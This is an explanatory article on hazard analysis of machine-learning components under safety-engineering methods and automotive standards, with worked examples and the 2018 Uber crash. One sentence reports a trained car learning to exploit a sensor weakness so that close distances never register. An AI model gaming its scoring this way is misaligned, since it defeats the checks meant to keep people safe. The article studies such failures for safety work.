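# Hazard Analysis of Machine-Learning Software: Methods, Records and Their Use in Certification

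## What hazard analysis is and what machine learning changes

Hazard analysis is the systematic search for ways a system could cause harm, and the written record of that search. Engineers of aircraft, railways, chemical plants, cars and medical devices do it before a product goes into use, and the certifier or regulator who must approve the product mostly sees the record. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a consensus study from the US National Academies, lists hazard analysis as the first of eight steps in a functional safety assessment, the usual engineering routine for systems that contain electronics and software. Risk assessment, mitigation, safety requirements, design, testing, maintenance and certification all draw on its results, so a hazard that nobody wrote down at the start tends to end up with no requirement and no test.

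The established methods of hazard analysis were developed for components that have a written specification and a known set of ways to fail. A hydraulic valve, for example, has a drawing and a pressure rating, and engineers have decades of experience of how valves stick and leak. A machine-learned component (a trained model and the processing around it, treated as one part of a larger system) has no such specification and no known set of ways to fail. Engineers already build these components into vehicles and medical equipment.

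### Harm, risk and two meanings of "hazard"

The National Academies use "harm" to mean injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Severity is how bad the harm is. Electropedia's *risk* (2013), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. Under this definition, a very rare reactor meltdown and a fairly common car crash can both count as serious risks. No system has zero risk. The National Academies call a system safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates in its setting, and that level can differ between a commercial and a military flight in the same aircraft.

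A component fails when it stops doing what its specification requires. Some failures are random, such as a bearing wearing out. Nobody can predict when a particular bearing will fail, but a manufacturer that has observed many bearings can estimate a failure rate. Systematic failures come from the design and recur whenever the same conditions recur. Software does not wear out, so its failures are systematic. Installing a second copy as a backup helps little, because both copies fail on the same input.

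"Hazard" has at least two meanings in current use. Electropedia's *hazard* (2013) defines it as a "potential source of harm", wording taken from ISO/IEC Guide 51, the guide to covering safety in standards. The UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) uses the same definition in its risk lexicon and notes that it is broad enough to include products, substances, processes and premises. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a hazard more narrowly, as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss in worst-case environmental conditions. Under this definition, a brake failure can cause a hazard but is not itself a hazard, and the handbook lists confusing hazards with their causes as a common mistake.

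The difference shows in what people write down. For a driverless warehouse truck, an analyst who looks for sources of harm may enter the moving truck, its battery and its forks, with labels such as "crushing hazard". An analyst who looks for states enters "truck is closer to a person than its stopping distance", which gives designers a condition to prevent and testers something to measure. Either list can be useful, but nobody can compare the two line by line, and a count of hazards means little to a reader who does not know which definition produced it. From here on, hazard means a state or condition of a system that can lead to harm. (Analysts of general-purpose AI models have stretched the word further, to cover things a model is able to do.)

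### Four methods on one truck

The truck can serve as a worked example, and all its numbers are invented. It carries pallets along warehouse aisles at 2 metres per second. A camera on the front sends 20 images a second to a detector, software that reports whether a person is ahead and how far away. A brake controller applies the brakes when the reported distance falls to 6 metres. The truck travels 1 metre in the half second between image and braking. At a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, it then travels another v²/2a = 4/2 = 2 metres, so its stopping distance is 3 metres. On a wet floor, with half the deceleration, the stopping distance is 5 metres. The detector is a trained neural network, but each method can begin by treating it like any other component.

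**Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)** works from the parts upward. The analyst lists every part with its function, asks how the part could fail to perform it, and traces the effects of each failure mode from the part to the whole truck. The analyst then completes the row with a rating and a decision on what to do.

| Part and function | Failure mode | Local effect | Effect on the truck | Severity | Detection and action |
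|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera: sends 20 images a second | Image freezes | Detector keeps receiving a picture of an empty aisle | Truck does not brake for a person who steps out | Death or serious injury | Number each image; brake if the number stops rising for 0.2 s |

FMEA examines single parts thoroughly but is weak on combinations of them. It is also hard to apply to the detector. An analyst can enter "misses a person" as a failure mode but cannot complete the row, because no design document specifies when or why a miss would occur.

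**Fault tree analysis** works backward from one unwanted event, such as "truck does not stop for a person ahead". The analyst asks what could directly cause it. An OR gate joins the causes if any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins them if all must occur together. The analyst then repeats the question for each cause until reaching basic events whose probability someone can estimate. Suppose the designers have added a laser scanner with its own line to the brakes. The truck fails to stop if the brakes fail OR no brake command arrives. No command arrives only if the camera chain sends no command AND the scanner sends no command. The camera chain sends no command if the image freezes OR the detector misses the person OR the controller crashes. Working back through the gates gives the cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the top event.

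| Cut set | Basic events | Probability per encounter | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Detector misses the person AND scanner misses the person | 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000 | The two misses are independent |

Everything hangs on the last column. A person lying on the floor is below the scanner's beam, and if nobody in the detector's training images was lying down, the detector may well miss that person too. One circumstance then triggers both events, and for such encounters the probability may be nearer to 1 than to 1 in 100,000. Leveson and Thomas have a more basic objection: an analyst can only put a probability on a failure that behaves randomly, and software and human beings do not satisfy that condition. (The American military standard rates software partly by how much control it has.)

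In a **hazard and operability study (HAZOP)**, a team takes one intended function at a time, states what should happen, and applies a list of guide words: no, more, less, early, late, other than. Where a word suggests a deviation that could occur, the team looks for its causes, consequences and existing safeguards. The function here is "detector reports a person to the brake controller within 0.2 seconds". "No" gives a missing report. "Other than" gives a report of something that is not a person, such as plastic wrap hanging off a pallet, which stops the truck unnecessarily and may tempt staff to switch the detector off.

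| Guide word | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | Report arrives 1 s late | Crowded scene overloads the processor | Truck needs 5 m to stop, or 7 m on a wet floor; the controller reacts at 6 m | None | Time-stamp reports; brake if one is overdue |

The late report causes harm only when the floor is wet, and a part-by-part list could easily miss that combination. HAZOP requires a clear statement of intent, though, because it looks for deviations from that intent.

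**System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)** treats safety as a problem of control. To show why this is useful, Leveson and Thomas describe accidents in which no part broke. On the Mars Polar Lander, the touchdown sensors produced false signals when the landing legs deployed. The software took these for a landing and shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. The false signals were expected, but nobody had included them in the software requirements.

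STPA has four steps. First, the analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, then write a constraint that rules out each hazard. For the truck, loss L-1 is death or injury, hazard H-1 is "truck is closer to a person than its stopping distance", and the constraint is that the truck must keep at least that distance from people. Second, they draw a control structure, a diagram that shows who or what commands each part of the system and what feedback comes back. A site supervisor sets speed limits for the brake controller, the controller commands the brakes, and the detector supplies the feedback. Third, they check every command for unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller does not give it; gives it when it should not; gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order; or holds it for too long or too short a time. For each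 unsafe control action, the analysts must state the context that makes it unsafe. Fourth, they write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could come about or why a correct command might not be carried out.

| Unsafe control action | Hazard | Constraint on the controller | Loss scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake controller stops braking too soon, while a person is still within stopping distance | H-1 | Keep braking until the path is clear | Person crouches to pick something up; detector no longer reports anyone; controller's stored picture of the aisle changes to "clear" |

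An unsafe control action includes its context, here "while a person is still within stopping distance", and that context has to be a fact about the world. Any error in the controller's model of the world belongs in the loss scenario. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a lander crash in the same form. The computer disables the thruster while the spacecraft is in the air, because the computer's internal model wrongly represents the craft as being on the ground.

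Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the causal scenarios that the older methods found and many more, at lower cost. They advocate the method and cite presentations at STPA workshops as evidence, so the claim needs support from other sources. They also call the four types of unsafe control action provably complete. That may well be true of the types, but no such proof covers the contexts, which analysts have to think of themselves, as someone did with the crouching person in the table.

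### The hazard log

Each method produces its own worksheets. The hazard log brings them together in one maintained record. Each hazard has an entry, which stays open until someone with authority closes it. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a military standard better known as MIL-STD-882E, calls the log a hazard tracking system. AcqNotes' *Element 2 Identify and Document Hazards*, a reference page on American defence procurement, lists the log's eight data elements. The entry below uses these elements and adds a row for causes.

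| Field | Entry for the warehouse truck |
|---|---|
| Hazard | H-1: moving truck is closer to a person than its stopping distance (3 m dry, 5 m wet) |
| Associated mishap | Truck strikes or crushes a person |
| Causes | Frozen image (FMEA); detector and scanner both miss the person (fault tree); late report on a wet floor (HAZOP); brakes released while a person crouches (STPA) |
| Risk assessments | Initial: death or serious injury, likely several times in the life of the fleet. Target: same severity, unlikely in the life of the fleet. Event (two-week trial, trained staff only, 1 m/s, detector version 2.3): same severity, unlikely during the trial |
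| Mitigations identified | Image counter; overdue-report brake; second, lower scanner beam; 1 m/s limit in shared aisles; separate aisles for people |
| Mitigations selected | All except separate aisles, for which the building is too narrow |
| Verification of risk reduction | Counter and overdue-report tests passed. Detector version 2.3 with scanner: no person missed in 3,000 staged encounters, all standing or walking. Lower beam not yet tested |
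| Status | Open |
| Risk acceptance | None; site safety manager to decide after the lower-beam test |

The verification row records 3,000 encounters without a joint miss. If the true rate of joint misses were 1 in 1,000, the chance of that result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so the test supports a rate below roughly 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence. The fault tree gave a rate of 1 in 100,000, and confirming that with the same kind of test would take about 300,000 encounters. The claim that the rate is a hundred times lower than the test can show rests on the assumption that the misses are independent. The test also included no one crouching or lying down.

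The acceptance row records a person's decision. The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation, so under that standard someone must take responsibility for the remaining risk. According to AcqNotes' *Manage Life-Cycle Risk*, the office responsible for a system maintains the log after the system enters service and considers changes to users, interfaces, hardware, software and missions, along with new accident data. According to a briefing on the standard from NDIA, the US National Defense Industrial Association, analysts must also consider mishap data and lessons from older, similar systems from the start, but many learned components have only a short history to draw on.

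### What learned software changes

The National Academies committee studied machine learning in physical systems such as automated vehicles, health care robots and the power grid, but not in chatbots. Its findings reflect the state of knowledge at the end of 2024 and are relevant to four assumptions behind the methods above.

#### The training data stands in for a specification

In a conventional design, every component has a written functional specification. The National Academies observe that the specification for a learned component is a set of training examples. An engineer can still write "report every person within 6 metres", and a HAZOP team can still apply its guide words to that sentence. But nobody can break "person" down into conditions on pixels that a reviewer could check, and the requirement can be traced only to a set of labelled images, not to the lines of code that fulfil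 it. The labels may also be wrong. If an annotator drew no box around a half-hidden worker, that image trains the detector to treat half-hidden workers as background.

Training examples are always an incomplete specification, because no one can photograph every combination of people, light, clothing and clutter. Safety then depends on inputs that fall between training examples getting outputs that fall between theirs. The National Academies note that some learning algorithms have inherent difficulty with this.

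Their proposed remedy starts with a catalogue of scenarios that divides up the operational design domain, the conditions under which the system is designed to work. For each scenario, the designers specify how much training data they need and how it must vary, which for the truck might include posture, clothing and lighting. They train on a first batch, plot accuracy against the amount of data, and extrapolate the curve to estimate how much more data they need to reach their target accuracy. Several teams can write the data requirements independently, and the committee regards good agreement between them as an important sign that the requirements are valid. Agreement is weaker evidence if the teams share the same training and experience, since they may all forget the person on the floor. Hazard analysis also matters earlier under this approach, because a scenario missing from the catalogue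 will probably be missing from both the training data and the tests. Tools for specifying and collecting data come first on the National Academies list of ten research gaps, followed by public benchmark data sets that are divided into scenarios, each labelled with how severe the harm could be.

#### Errors come from the design, but only statistics describe them

The detector's numerical parameters stay fixed after training, so the same image normally produces the same answer. A missed person is therefore a systematic failure, as defined earlier. In ordinary software, an engineer can trace such a failure to a faulty line of code and describe exactly when it will recur. A neural network's rule is spread over millions or billions of parameters, which the National Academies consider impossible to inspect for gaps and errors. Engineers have to count the network's mistakes on a sample of inputs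 instead.

A count of that kind depends on the sample. Suppose the detector misses 1 percent of people who are standing and 20 percent of people who are crouching. If 2 percent of encounters involve someone crouching, the overall miss rate is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 20, or about 1.4 percent. If the warehouse then moves its fastest-selling goods to the bottom shelves and the share of encounters with someone crouching rises to 20 percent, the miss rate becomes 4.8 percent, even though the detector hasn't changed. The National Academies call this distribution shift. They explain that learned components are prone to it because training lowers the average error, and the easiest way to do that is often to do well on common cases at the expense of rare ones. They describe the same problem in medical imaging, when a system trained at a university hospital is adopted by a hospital with a very different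 mix of patients.

A model can also score well by using the wrong evidence. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. Such shortcuts are worse for a fault tree than a high error rate, because they cause misses under particular conditions that may also affect other sensors.

The National Academies compare the 97.0 percent accuracy of the best vision algorithm on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, with a common requirement of one error in a billion for safety-critical systems. The comparison is rough because the accuracy figure comes from a 2019 paper and counts errors per image, while safety standards often count dangerous failures per hour of operation. Still, a 3 percent error rate would have to be halved about 25 times to reach one in a billion, so vision models could improve a good deal and still fall short. The committee proposes building systems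 that can tolerate an unreliable component, for instance by adding radar or lidar, or by having the component output an uncertainty estimate so that the truck slows down when the detector's uncertainty is high. Extra sensors again raise the question of independence. Uncertainty estimates help only if they are calibrated, meaning that the component is right in 99 percent of the cases to which it assigns 99 percent confidence.

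Six of the ten research gaps in the National Academies agenda belong here:

- learning algorithms, with the theory to match, for training by scenario;
- ways to prevent or detect the learning of non-causal relationships;
- explanations of individual predictions that scale to large models;
- general methods for representing uncertainty about complex predictions;
- general methods for calibrating such uncertainty;
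- formal verification of neural networks, where researchers at the time of writing tested their methods on small image sets and were orders of magnitude behind the perception models in use.

#### Inputs include things that nobody foresaw

In all four methods, analysts list what they can imagine going wrong, and designers of older machines kept that list manageable by restricting what could reach the machine. Learned components often operate in what the National Academies call open worlds, where new kinds of object appear even within the design domain. The warehouse is an easy case by comparison, and the National Academies committee contrasts the fairly predictable surroundings of a warehouse device with those of a self-driving car. Even so, a visitor in a wheelchair or a worker in a reflective cooling suit may one day enter the aisle.

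The obvious safeguard is a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input is unlike anything in the training data. But a network learns to represent only the features its training task requires, so the detector can miss a new object that differs in other ways. Developers also have trouble testing the detector, because any unusual objects they collect usually go into the training data and are then no longer novel. They can hold some back for testing, but the result is valid only if those objects resemble the unexpected ones the system will encounter later, and the National Academies state that nobody can check this before deployment. The same doubt applies to any system meant to detect when the truck has left its design domain, particularly if it uses a learned component to assess the light or the floor.

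Some unforeseen inputs are deliberate. Researchers have used stickers to fool vision systems in the real world. The National Academies cite a best accuracy of little more than 70 percent on one well-established benchmark of resistance to such attacks.

#### Retraining changes the component

Because systems in open worlds keep encountering new things, the National Academies require an "outer loop" for them: detect the new thing, collect data on it, retrain, and adjust the rest of the system to match. For the truck, this means photographing people in cooling suits and releasing detector version 2.4. The new version may detect these people reliably but miss some of the half-hidden workers that version 2.3 found, because retraining can alter any of the parameters. In their discussion of testing, the National Academies warn that small changes to data, parameters or surroundings can have very large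 effects on behaviour.

The 3,000 staged encounters recorded in the log are evidence about version 2.3, but each retraining in the loop produces a new version. The Department of Defense ties what it calls event risk to a specified configuration of hardware and software, and a retrained detector is a different configuration. Most sectors already require manufacturers to control versions and to test and re-certify after changes. The National Academies expect that learned components will require expanded rules and continuous monitoring in service, but they do not say how much of the old evidence manufacturers may reuse for a new version. Allowing no reuse would make updates so expensive that known dangers stay unfixed, while allowing full reuse would leave the log describing a component that no longer exists. The ninth research gap, on evaluating whole applications across their life cycle, covers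 part of this problem. The tenth is the need for metrics and guardrails tied to specific tasks and operating scenarios.

### Four questions for any analysis

All ten research gaps concern the learned component and the evidence about it. None concerns the method by which analysts search for hazards, although the National Academies describe the heart of safety engineering as exhaustively identifying every harm a system could cause. The nearest they come is an open question in their discussion of risk, where the National Academies ask whether anyone can estimate how many kinds of object are absent from the training data. A reviewer of an actual hazard analysis has to ask more than that:

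1. How did the analysts find the hazards? The answer should name the method and the definition of hazard they started from, and say whether the search covered the training data as well as the finished system.
2. How did they rate them? A likelihood for a learned component needs a stated population of inputs, and some schemes avoid likelihood altogether.
3. How did they record them? Someone who was not in the room should be able to follow an entry from the harm to its causes, controls and evidence, and to see which version of the model the evidence belongs to.
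4. How does anyone know that the list is complete enough? A finished worksheet shows that the analysts answered every prompt they had. Whether the prompts reached the person lying on the floor is a separate matter, and it needs evidence from outside the worksheet, such as a second team's list or incidents in service.

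## A battery estimator and a self-driving car: hazard analysis under the automotive standards

A carmaker that puts a trained model into a vehicle may have to apply three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers harm from systems that work as built but perform too poorly for the situation or have a gap in their specification. ISO/PAS 8800 adds rules for the AI parts. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* that a function with complex sensors such as cameras or radar needs all three, while a battery estimator needs only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800.

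### How ISO 26262 rates a hazard

Part 3 of ISO 26262 sets out the hazard analysis. Analysts first write an item definition, which describes the vehicle function being analyzed. They then list the ways that function could malfunction, pair each malfunction with driving situations, and rate every pair on three scales.

| Class | Severity | Exposure to the situation | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
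| 0 | No injuries | – | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simple to control |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
| 4 | – | High probability | – |

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table that converts the three classes into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). When all three classes are 1 or above, the table gives the same result as adding their numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, the most demanding level; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower sums are labelled QM, for "quality management", and carry no safety requirements under the standard. Some self-steering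 failures reach ASIL D, while the loss of both rear lights is ASIL A.

This sum does not include the probability that the software fails, because exposure describes only how often the vehicle is in the situation. Analysts can therefore rate a function that contains a trained model without knowing the model's error rate, and the rating does not provide a target error rate. The rating sets how rigorous the work must be, with higher levels calling for more demanding design and test techniques. The level attaches to a safety goal, and every requirement derived from that goal inherits it.

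Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm assess a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A perception model judges whether the car is on a suitable road. The hazard is that the feature activates on a similar road near a motorway, where the car could hit other vehicles from the side. The analysts rate this hazard at severity 2, exposure 2 and controllability 2, which add up to 6 and give a result of QM.

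A one-step increase in the severity, exposure or controllability class would have raised the rating from QM to ASIL A, and the controllability class is open to doubt. The analysts justify the QM rating on the grounds that the driver is responsible for activating the feature only where it is allowed. But in their scenario the car offers the feature where it is not allowed, and they acknowledge that drivers may not know the conditions for safe activation.

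### Five problems in 2017

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, compared the standard's 2011 first edition with the way engineers develop learned components. They found five problems, the most basic being its definition of a hazard. ISO 26262 restricts the term to a potential source of harm "caused by malfunctioning behaviour of the item". A driver who comes to trust automatic steering and stops watching the road can be hurt even though nothing has malfunctioned. The standard already required carmakers to deal with foreseeable misuse, but Salay and colleagues thought this too simple, because automation can erode a driver's skill and attention without any misuse. They wanted the definition to include harm from the interaction between people and vehicle.

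They did not think every strange behaviour of a learned component needed a new definition. In one of their examples, a car trained by trial and error loses points for driving too close to other cars, and it learns to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that they never register the short distance. Analysts can trace this surprising failure to a fault in the scoring rule, so it fits the existing standard.

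Salay and colleagues next considered faults in a learned component, which can lie in the layout of its network, its learning algorithm or its training set. They recommended tools made for finding such faults. They saw nothing special in the failure modes because these faults, like most software faults, produce a wrong output for some input. This is correct, but it doesn't help anyone complete an FMEA row such as the warehouse truck's "misses a person".

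The remaining problems concern development:

- **Training sets.** ISO 26262 assumes a complete specification at every level of design, which training data cannot supply. Salay and colleagues suggested partial specifications where possible, such as a rule that rejects any "pedestrian" more than 9 feet tall. At high ASILs they doubted that more data could ever lower the error rate enough, and called for redundant recognisers or a fixed envelope of safe behaviour.
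- **Extent of use.** A single network can turn camera images directly into steering commands. The standard relies on an architecture of separate parts that an assessor can understand one by one, so Salay and colleagues advised against such end-to-end designs.
- **Software techniques.** The standard lists 34 techniques for individual software units. About 40 percent do not apply to a learned component at all. The rule against using one variable name for several purposes, for example, has no counterpart in a neural network.

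Developers have nevertheless continued to work on end-to-end driving. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) apply a safety-case template to it in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, a collaboration between the University of Warwick and the driving-software company Wayve. They note that such a system is hard to justify by standards alone because validated standards are lacking.

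### The pedestrian missing from the design

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The operator in the driver's seat was looking down towards her phone. The American accident investigators' report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019), gives the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment as a contributing factor.

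Uber's design made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians. The software assigned each detected object to a class and predicted its path from the object's earlier positions and the usual goal of its class. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions.

| Seconds before impact | Class assigned | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path | None |
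| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, later alternating with other | Stationary, or along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Emergency recognised; braking suppressed for 1 second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Alert to operator; gradual slowdown planned |

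The car was about 107 metres from the woman when its radar first detected her, and roughly 22 metres away when its software recognised an emergency. It was travelling at 43 miles per hour, or 19.3 metres per second, and Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, so stopping would have taken v²/2a = 373/14, or about 27 metres, even if full braking had begun at once. The software instead waited a second, because Uber feared that the car would react harshly to false alarms. It then did not brake hard, because Uber had ruled out hard braking when it could only soften a collision.

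The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, which makes the hazard difficult to find under ISO 26262. The standard defines malfunctioning as departing from the item definition, so if that definition leaves out people who cross between crosswalks, a failure to predict their path is not a malfunction. The analysis then has no row for it, and no safety goal, requirement or test follows. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW secured approval for its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, and it makes the same point about potholes. Unless the item definition requires the car to adapt to bad road surfaces, applying the standard produces no safety requirement about them.

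People at Uber knew about jaywalkers. Trainers used motorised dummies to prepare operators for them, operators told investigators that they met them routinely, and the fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. But Uber used this knowledge in training operators and not in designing the software, which left the operator as the main safeguard. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one in autumn 2017. It had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off in autonomous mode, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, and its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them.

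A reviewer could have spotted the gap before the crash by comparing the operators' training material with the software's list of situations. After the crash, Uber added jaywalking as a possible goal, kept earlier positions when an object's class changed, and removed the one-second delay. The NTSB reports that in Uber's simulation of the same crash, the revised software braked more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact. The simulation is good evidence that Uber fixed the known omission, but it cannot show whether there are others.

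### Harm without a fault

According to its scope statement, ISO 26262 "does not address the nominal performance of E/E systems" (electrical and electronic systems). ISO 21448, published as a full standard in 2022, covers that area, which engineers call the safety of the intended functionality. It deals with insufficiencies in a component's performance and in the specification. Either can lead to harm when a triggering condition occurs. The Tempe crash fits this description well. The unstable classification was a performance limit, the missing goal was a gap in the specification, and the triggering condition was a person walking a bicycle across the road between crosswalks.

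The two standards can lead to different conclusions about the same hazard. Abbaspour and colleagues reassessed the hands-off feature under ISO 21448, which uses the classes for severity and controllability but not exposure. If both are above zero, the team must assess the residual risk. The feature scored 2 on both, so a hazard that needed no safety requirements under ISO 26262 now needed further work. They warn that engineers often read QM as "not safety-relevant" and stop there, and they want a full ISO 21448 assessment for every AI perception component, whatever its rating. Their example supports the warning, although they assumed the residual risk was too high without estimating it.

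To judge residual risk, a carmaker needs an acceptance criterion, such as that the function be at least as safe as a competent human driver, or that its benefits outweigh the new risks it creates. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system with an attentive driver. No driver can control a violent swerve, so that hazard is rated ASIL D, but a simple limit on steering force prevents it without relying on perception. A gentle drift out of the lane is easy to correct and is usually rated QM. ISO 21448 then lets the carmaker set an acceptable rate for the drift, such as one failure in 1,000 hours, and show in road tests that the system meets it.

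### A safety lifecycle for the trained model

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. It is a "publicly available specification", which ranks below a full international standard. ISO defines its subject as unwanted vehicle behaviour due to insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements. The specification covers the trained model, but a conventional pre-processing step stays under ISO 26262 even when it is part of the AI system.

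The lifecycle begins with safety requirements for the AI system. Developers derive them from the requirements set in the vehicle design, a definition of the possible inputs, desired properties such as robustness, safety analyses, and weaknesses found in operation. They link each requirement to requirements on the data, build and test the model, and monitor it in service. A modified model needs new approval before release. If the model cannot meet a requirement, the vehicle's designers have to change something else, for example by narrowing the operating conditions or adding a second sensor.

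For the safety analysis itself, Abbaspour and colleagues list FMEA, fault trees, HAZOP and STPA among the suitable methods, so analysts search for hazards much as they did before. What changes is the work that follows the search. For the hands-off feature, Abbaspour and colleagues derived nine requirements on the model that checks whether the car is inside its operational design domain. Five of them show the range of starting points:

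| Starting point | Requirement on the model or system |
|---|---|
| Robustness | Lose less than 1% accuracy when the satellite position is off by 5 metres |
| Reliability | At least 99% correct classifications, and no more than one false one in ten hours |
| Safety analysis: model misses that the car is leaving the domain | If confidence falls below 0.80, request a safe state within 100 milliseconds |
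| Known weakness: sensors drift | Check camera and satellite positioning every 10 minutes |
| Measure outside the car: maps go out of date | Synchronise the map every 24 hours or restrict autonomous driving |

A reviewer can trace each requirement to its reason, which is an improvement over an accuracy figure alone. The numbers are less convincing. The model has to produce at least five confidence scores a second, or 180,000 in ten hours. If each score counts as a classification, the required 99 percent accuracy allows 1,800 errors in that time, but the same requirement also sets a limit of one error. Abbaspour and colleagues present the list as a proof of concept and do not derive the figures from a level of risk.

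### From battery gas to a stuck bit

Skoglund and colleagues, at the Swedish research institute RISE, traced the steps from a vehicle hazard to actual tests, using the example of a neural network that estimates how full an electric car's battery is from its voltage, current and temperature. If the estimate is too low, the car may go on charging a full battery. Overcharging can produce heat, break down the electrolyte and, in extreme cases, start thermal runaway, a self-sustaining rise in temperature. The most severe hazard they name is battery gas in the passenger compartment.

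The design places a simple, conventional monitor beside the network. The monitor reads voltage and temperature and can block an estimate that might lead to thermal runaway. Engineers can then develop the monitor to a high integrity level under ISO 26262 and set less stringent requirements for the network. This works fully only if the monitor can catch every type of network failure. Otherwise the network must still meet some safety requirements, which fall under ISO/PAS 8800.

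To find out which concerns remain for the network, Skoglund and colleagues treated the estimator as a sensor and went through the sensor failures listed in ISO 26262: signals that are out of range, offset, stuck at a plausible value, or oscillating. They assigned each safety measure to the monitor or to the network. The three concerns that remained for the network were detecting failures during operation, detecting static failures with test patterns, and handling out-of-range inputs.

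They then tested part of the concern about static failures on an existing network, whose training data came from six mixed discharge cycles of one type of battery cell. In each experiment they held a single bit of one input at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge and compared the estimates with those from clean data. With 62 bits, three inputs and two stuck values, that makes 372 combinations. Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors, followed by current and then temperature. For bits stuck at 1, the effect depended strongly on how full the battery was:

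| Input | Bit with the widest effect | Where the effect appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 11 | Below about 44% charge |
| Current | 12 | Above about 72.6% charge |
| Temperature | 12 | Below 32.9% charge |

The number format explains much of this pattern. Bits 2 to 12 of a 64-bit number hold its exponent, and the software scales all inputs to lie between 0 and 1. For a value between 0.25 and 0.5, bit 11 is normally 0, and forcing it to 1 multiplies the value by four. The scaled voltage drops below 0.5 as the battery empties, so the fault is harmless at first and serious later. The network's internal weighting is harder to explain. Bits stuck at 0 changed the temperature data more than any other input's data, but the temperature faults changed the estimates least.

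The record is easy to follow from hazard to test, but Skoglund and colleagues assign the hazard no ASIL and set no maximum error, so there is no criterion by which the network could pass or fail. Both of their error measures treat overestimates and underestimates alike, although only an underestimate leads to the hazard. The data also cover only discharging, while overcharging happens during charging. Skoglund and colleagues argue that an underestimate at the end of a discharge carries over into the next charge, which is plausible but untested.

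They conclude from the results that the monitor must detect stuck inputs, but they have not yet evaluated it. The most damaging faults were in the voltage, which the monitor also reads, so a single stuck sensor could give both the estimator and the monitor wrong readings unless the monitor has its own voltage sensor.

### Where the component's target comes from

Someone would have to derive a maximum error for the battery estimator. Werling and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to break down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. ISO 26262 calls for engineers to fix every error they find, which is impossible for a perception model because it will always make some. ISO 21448 recommends the breakdown but, in their view, is vague about how to do it.

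The gap matters most from Level 3 upward, where the driver may look away from the road until the car signals them to take over. When the driver is attentive, a carmaker can test the whole vehicle against a modest target, as in the lane-keeping example. At Level 3 the driver is no longer an immediate backup, so the components have to be far more reliable, and a large fleet could need many years to drive enough kilometres to prove that they are.

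BMW's answer was to measure the components and calculate the risk of the whole system by simulation. Werling and colleagues give an example with three sensors, in which the car brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. Allowing for the small sample, Werling and colleagues estimate miss rates of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The car fails to brake if at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian, which has a probability of about (1×2 + 1×3 + 2×3)/1,002², or 1.1 in 100,000. Testing the complete system as a black box would take about 100,000 encounters to support the same figure.

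As with the warehouse truck, the saving depends on the sensors missing people independently of one another. Suppose that in one encounter in 10,000, two of the sensors cannot detect the person. The failure rate is then at least 10 in 100,000, about nine times the calculated figure, and a sample of 1,000 encounters has a 90 percent chance of containing no such encounter. Werling and colleagues state this assumption, and their framework includes a separate analysis of dependence between components.

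Abbaspour and colleagues give a partial answer for ISO/PAS 8800. They assign each AI requirement a measurable quantity, test it over many scenarios, estimate the resulting risk and compare that risk with a vehicle-level target, such as one undesired event per million kilometres. If the risk is too high, they tighten the requirements, for instance by raising a confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85.

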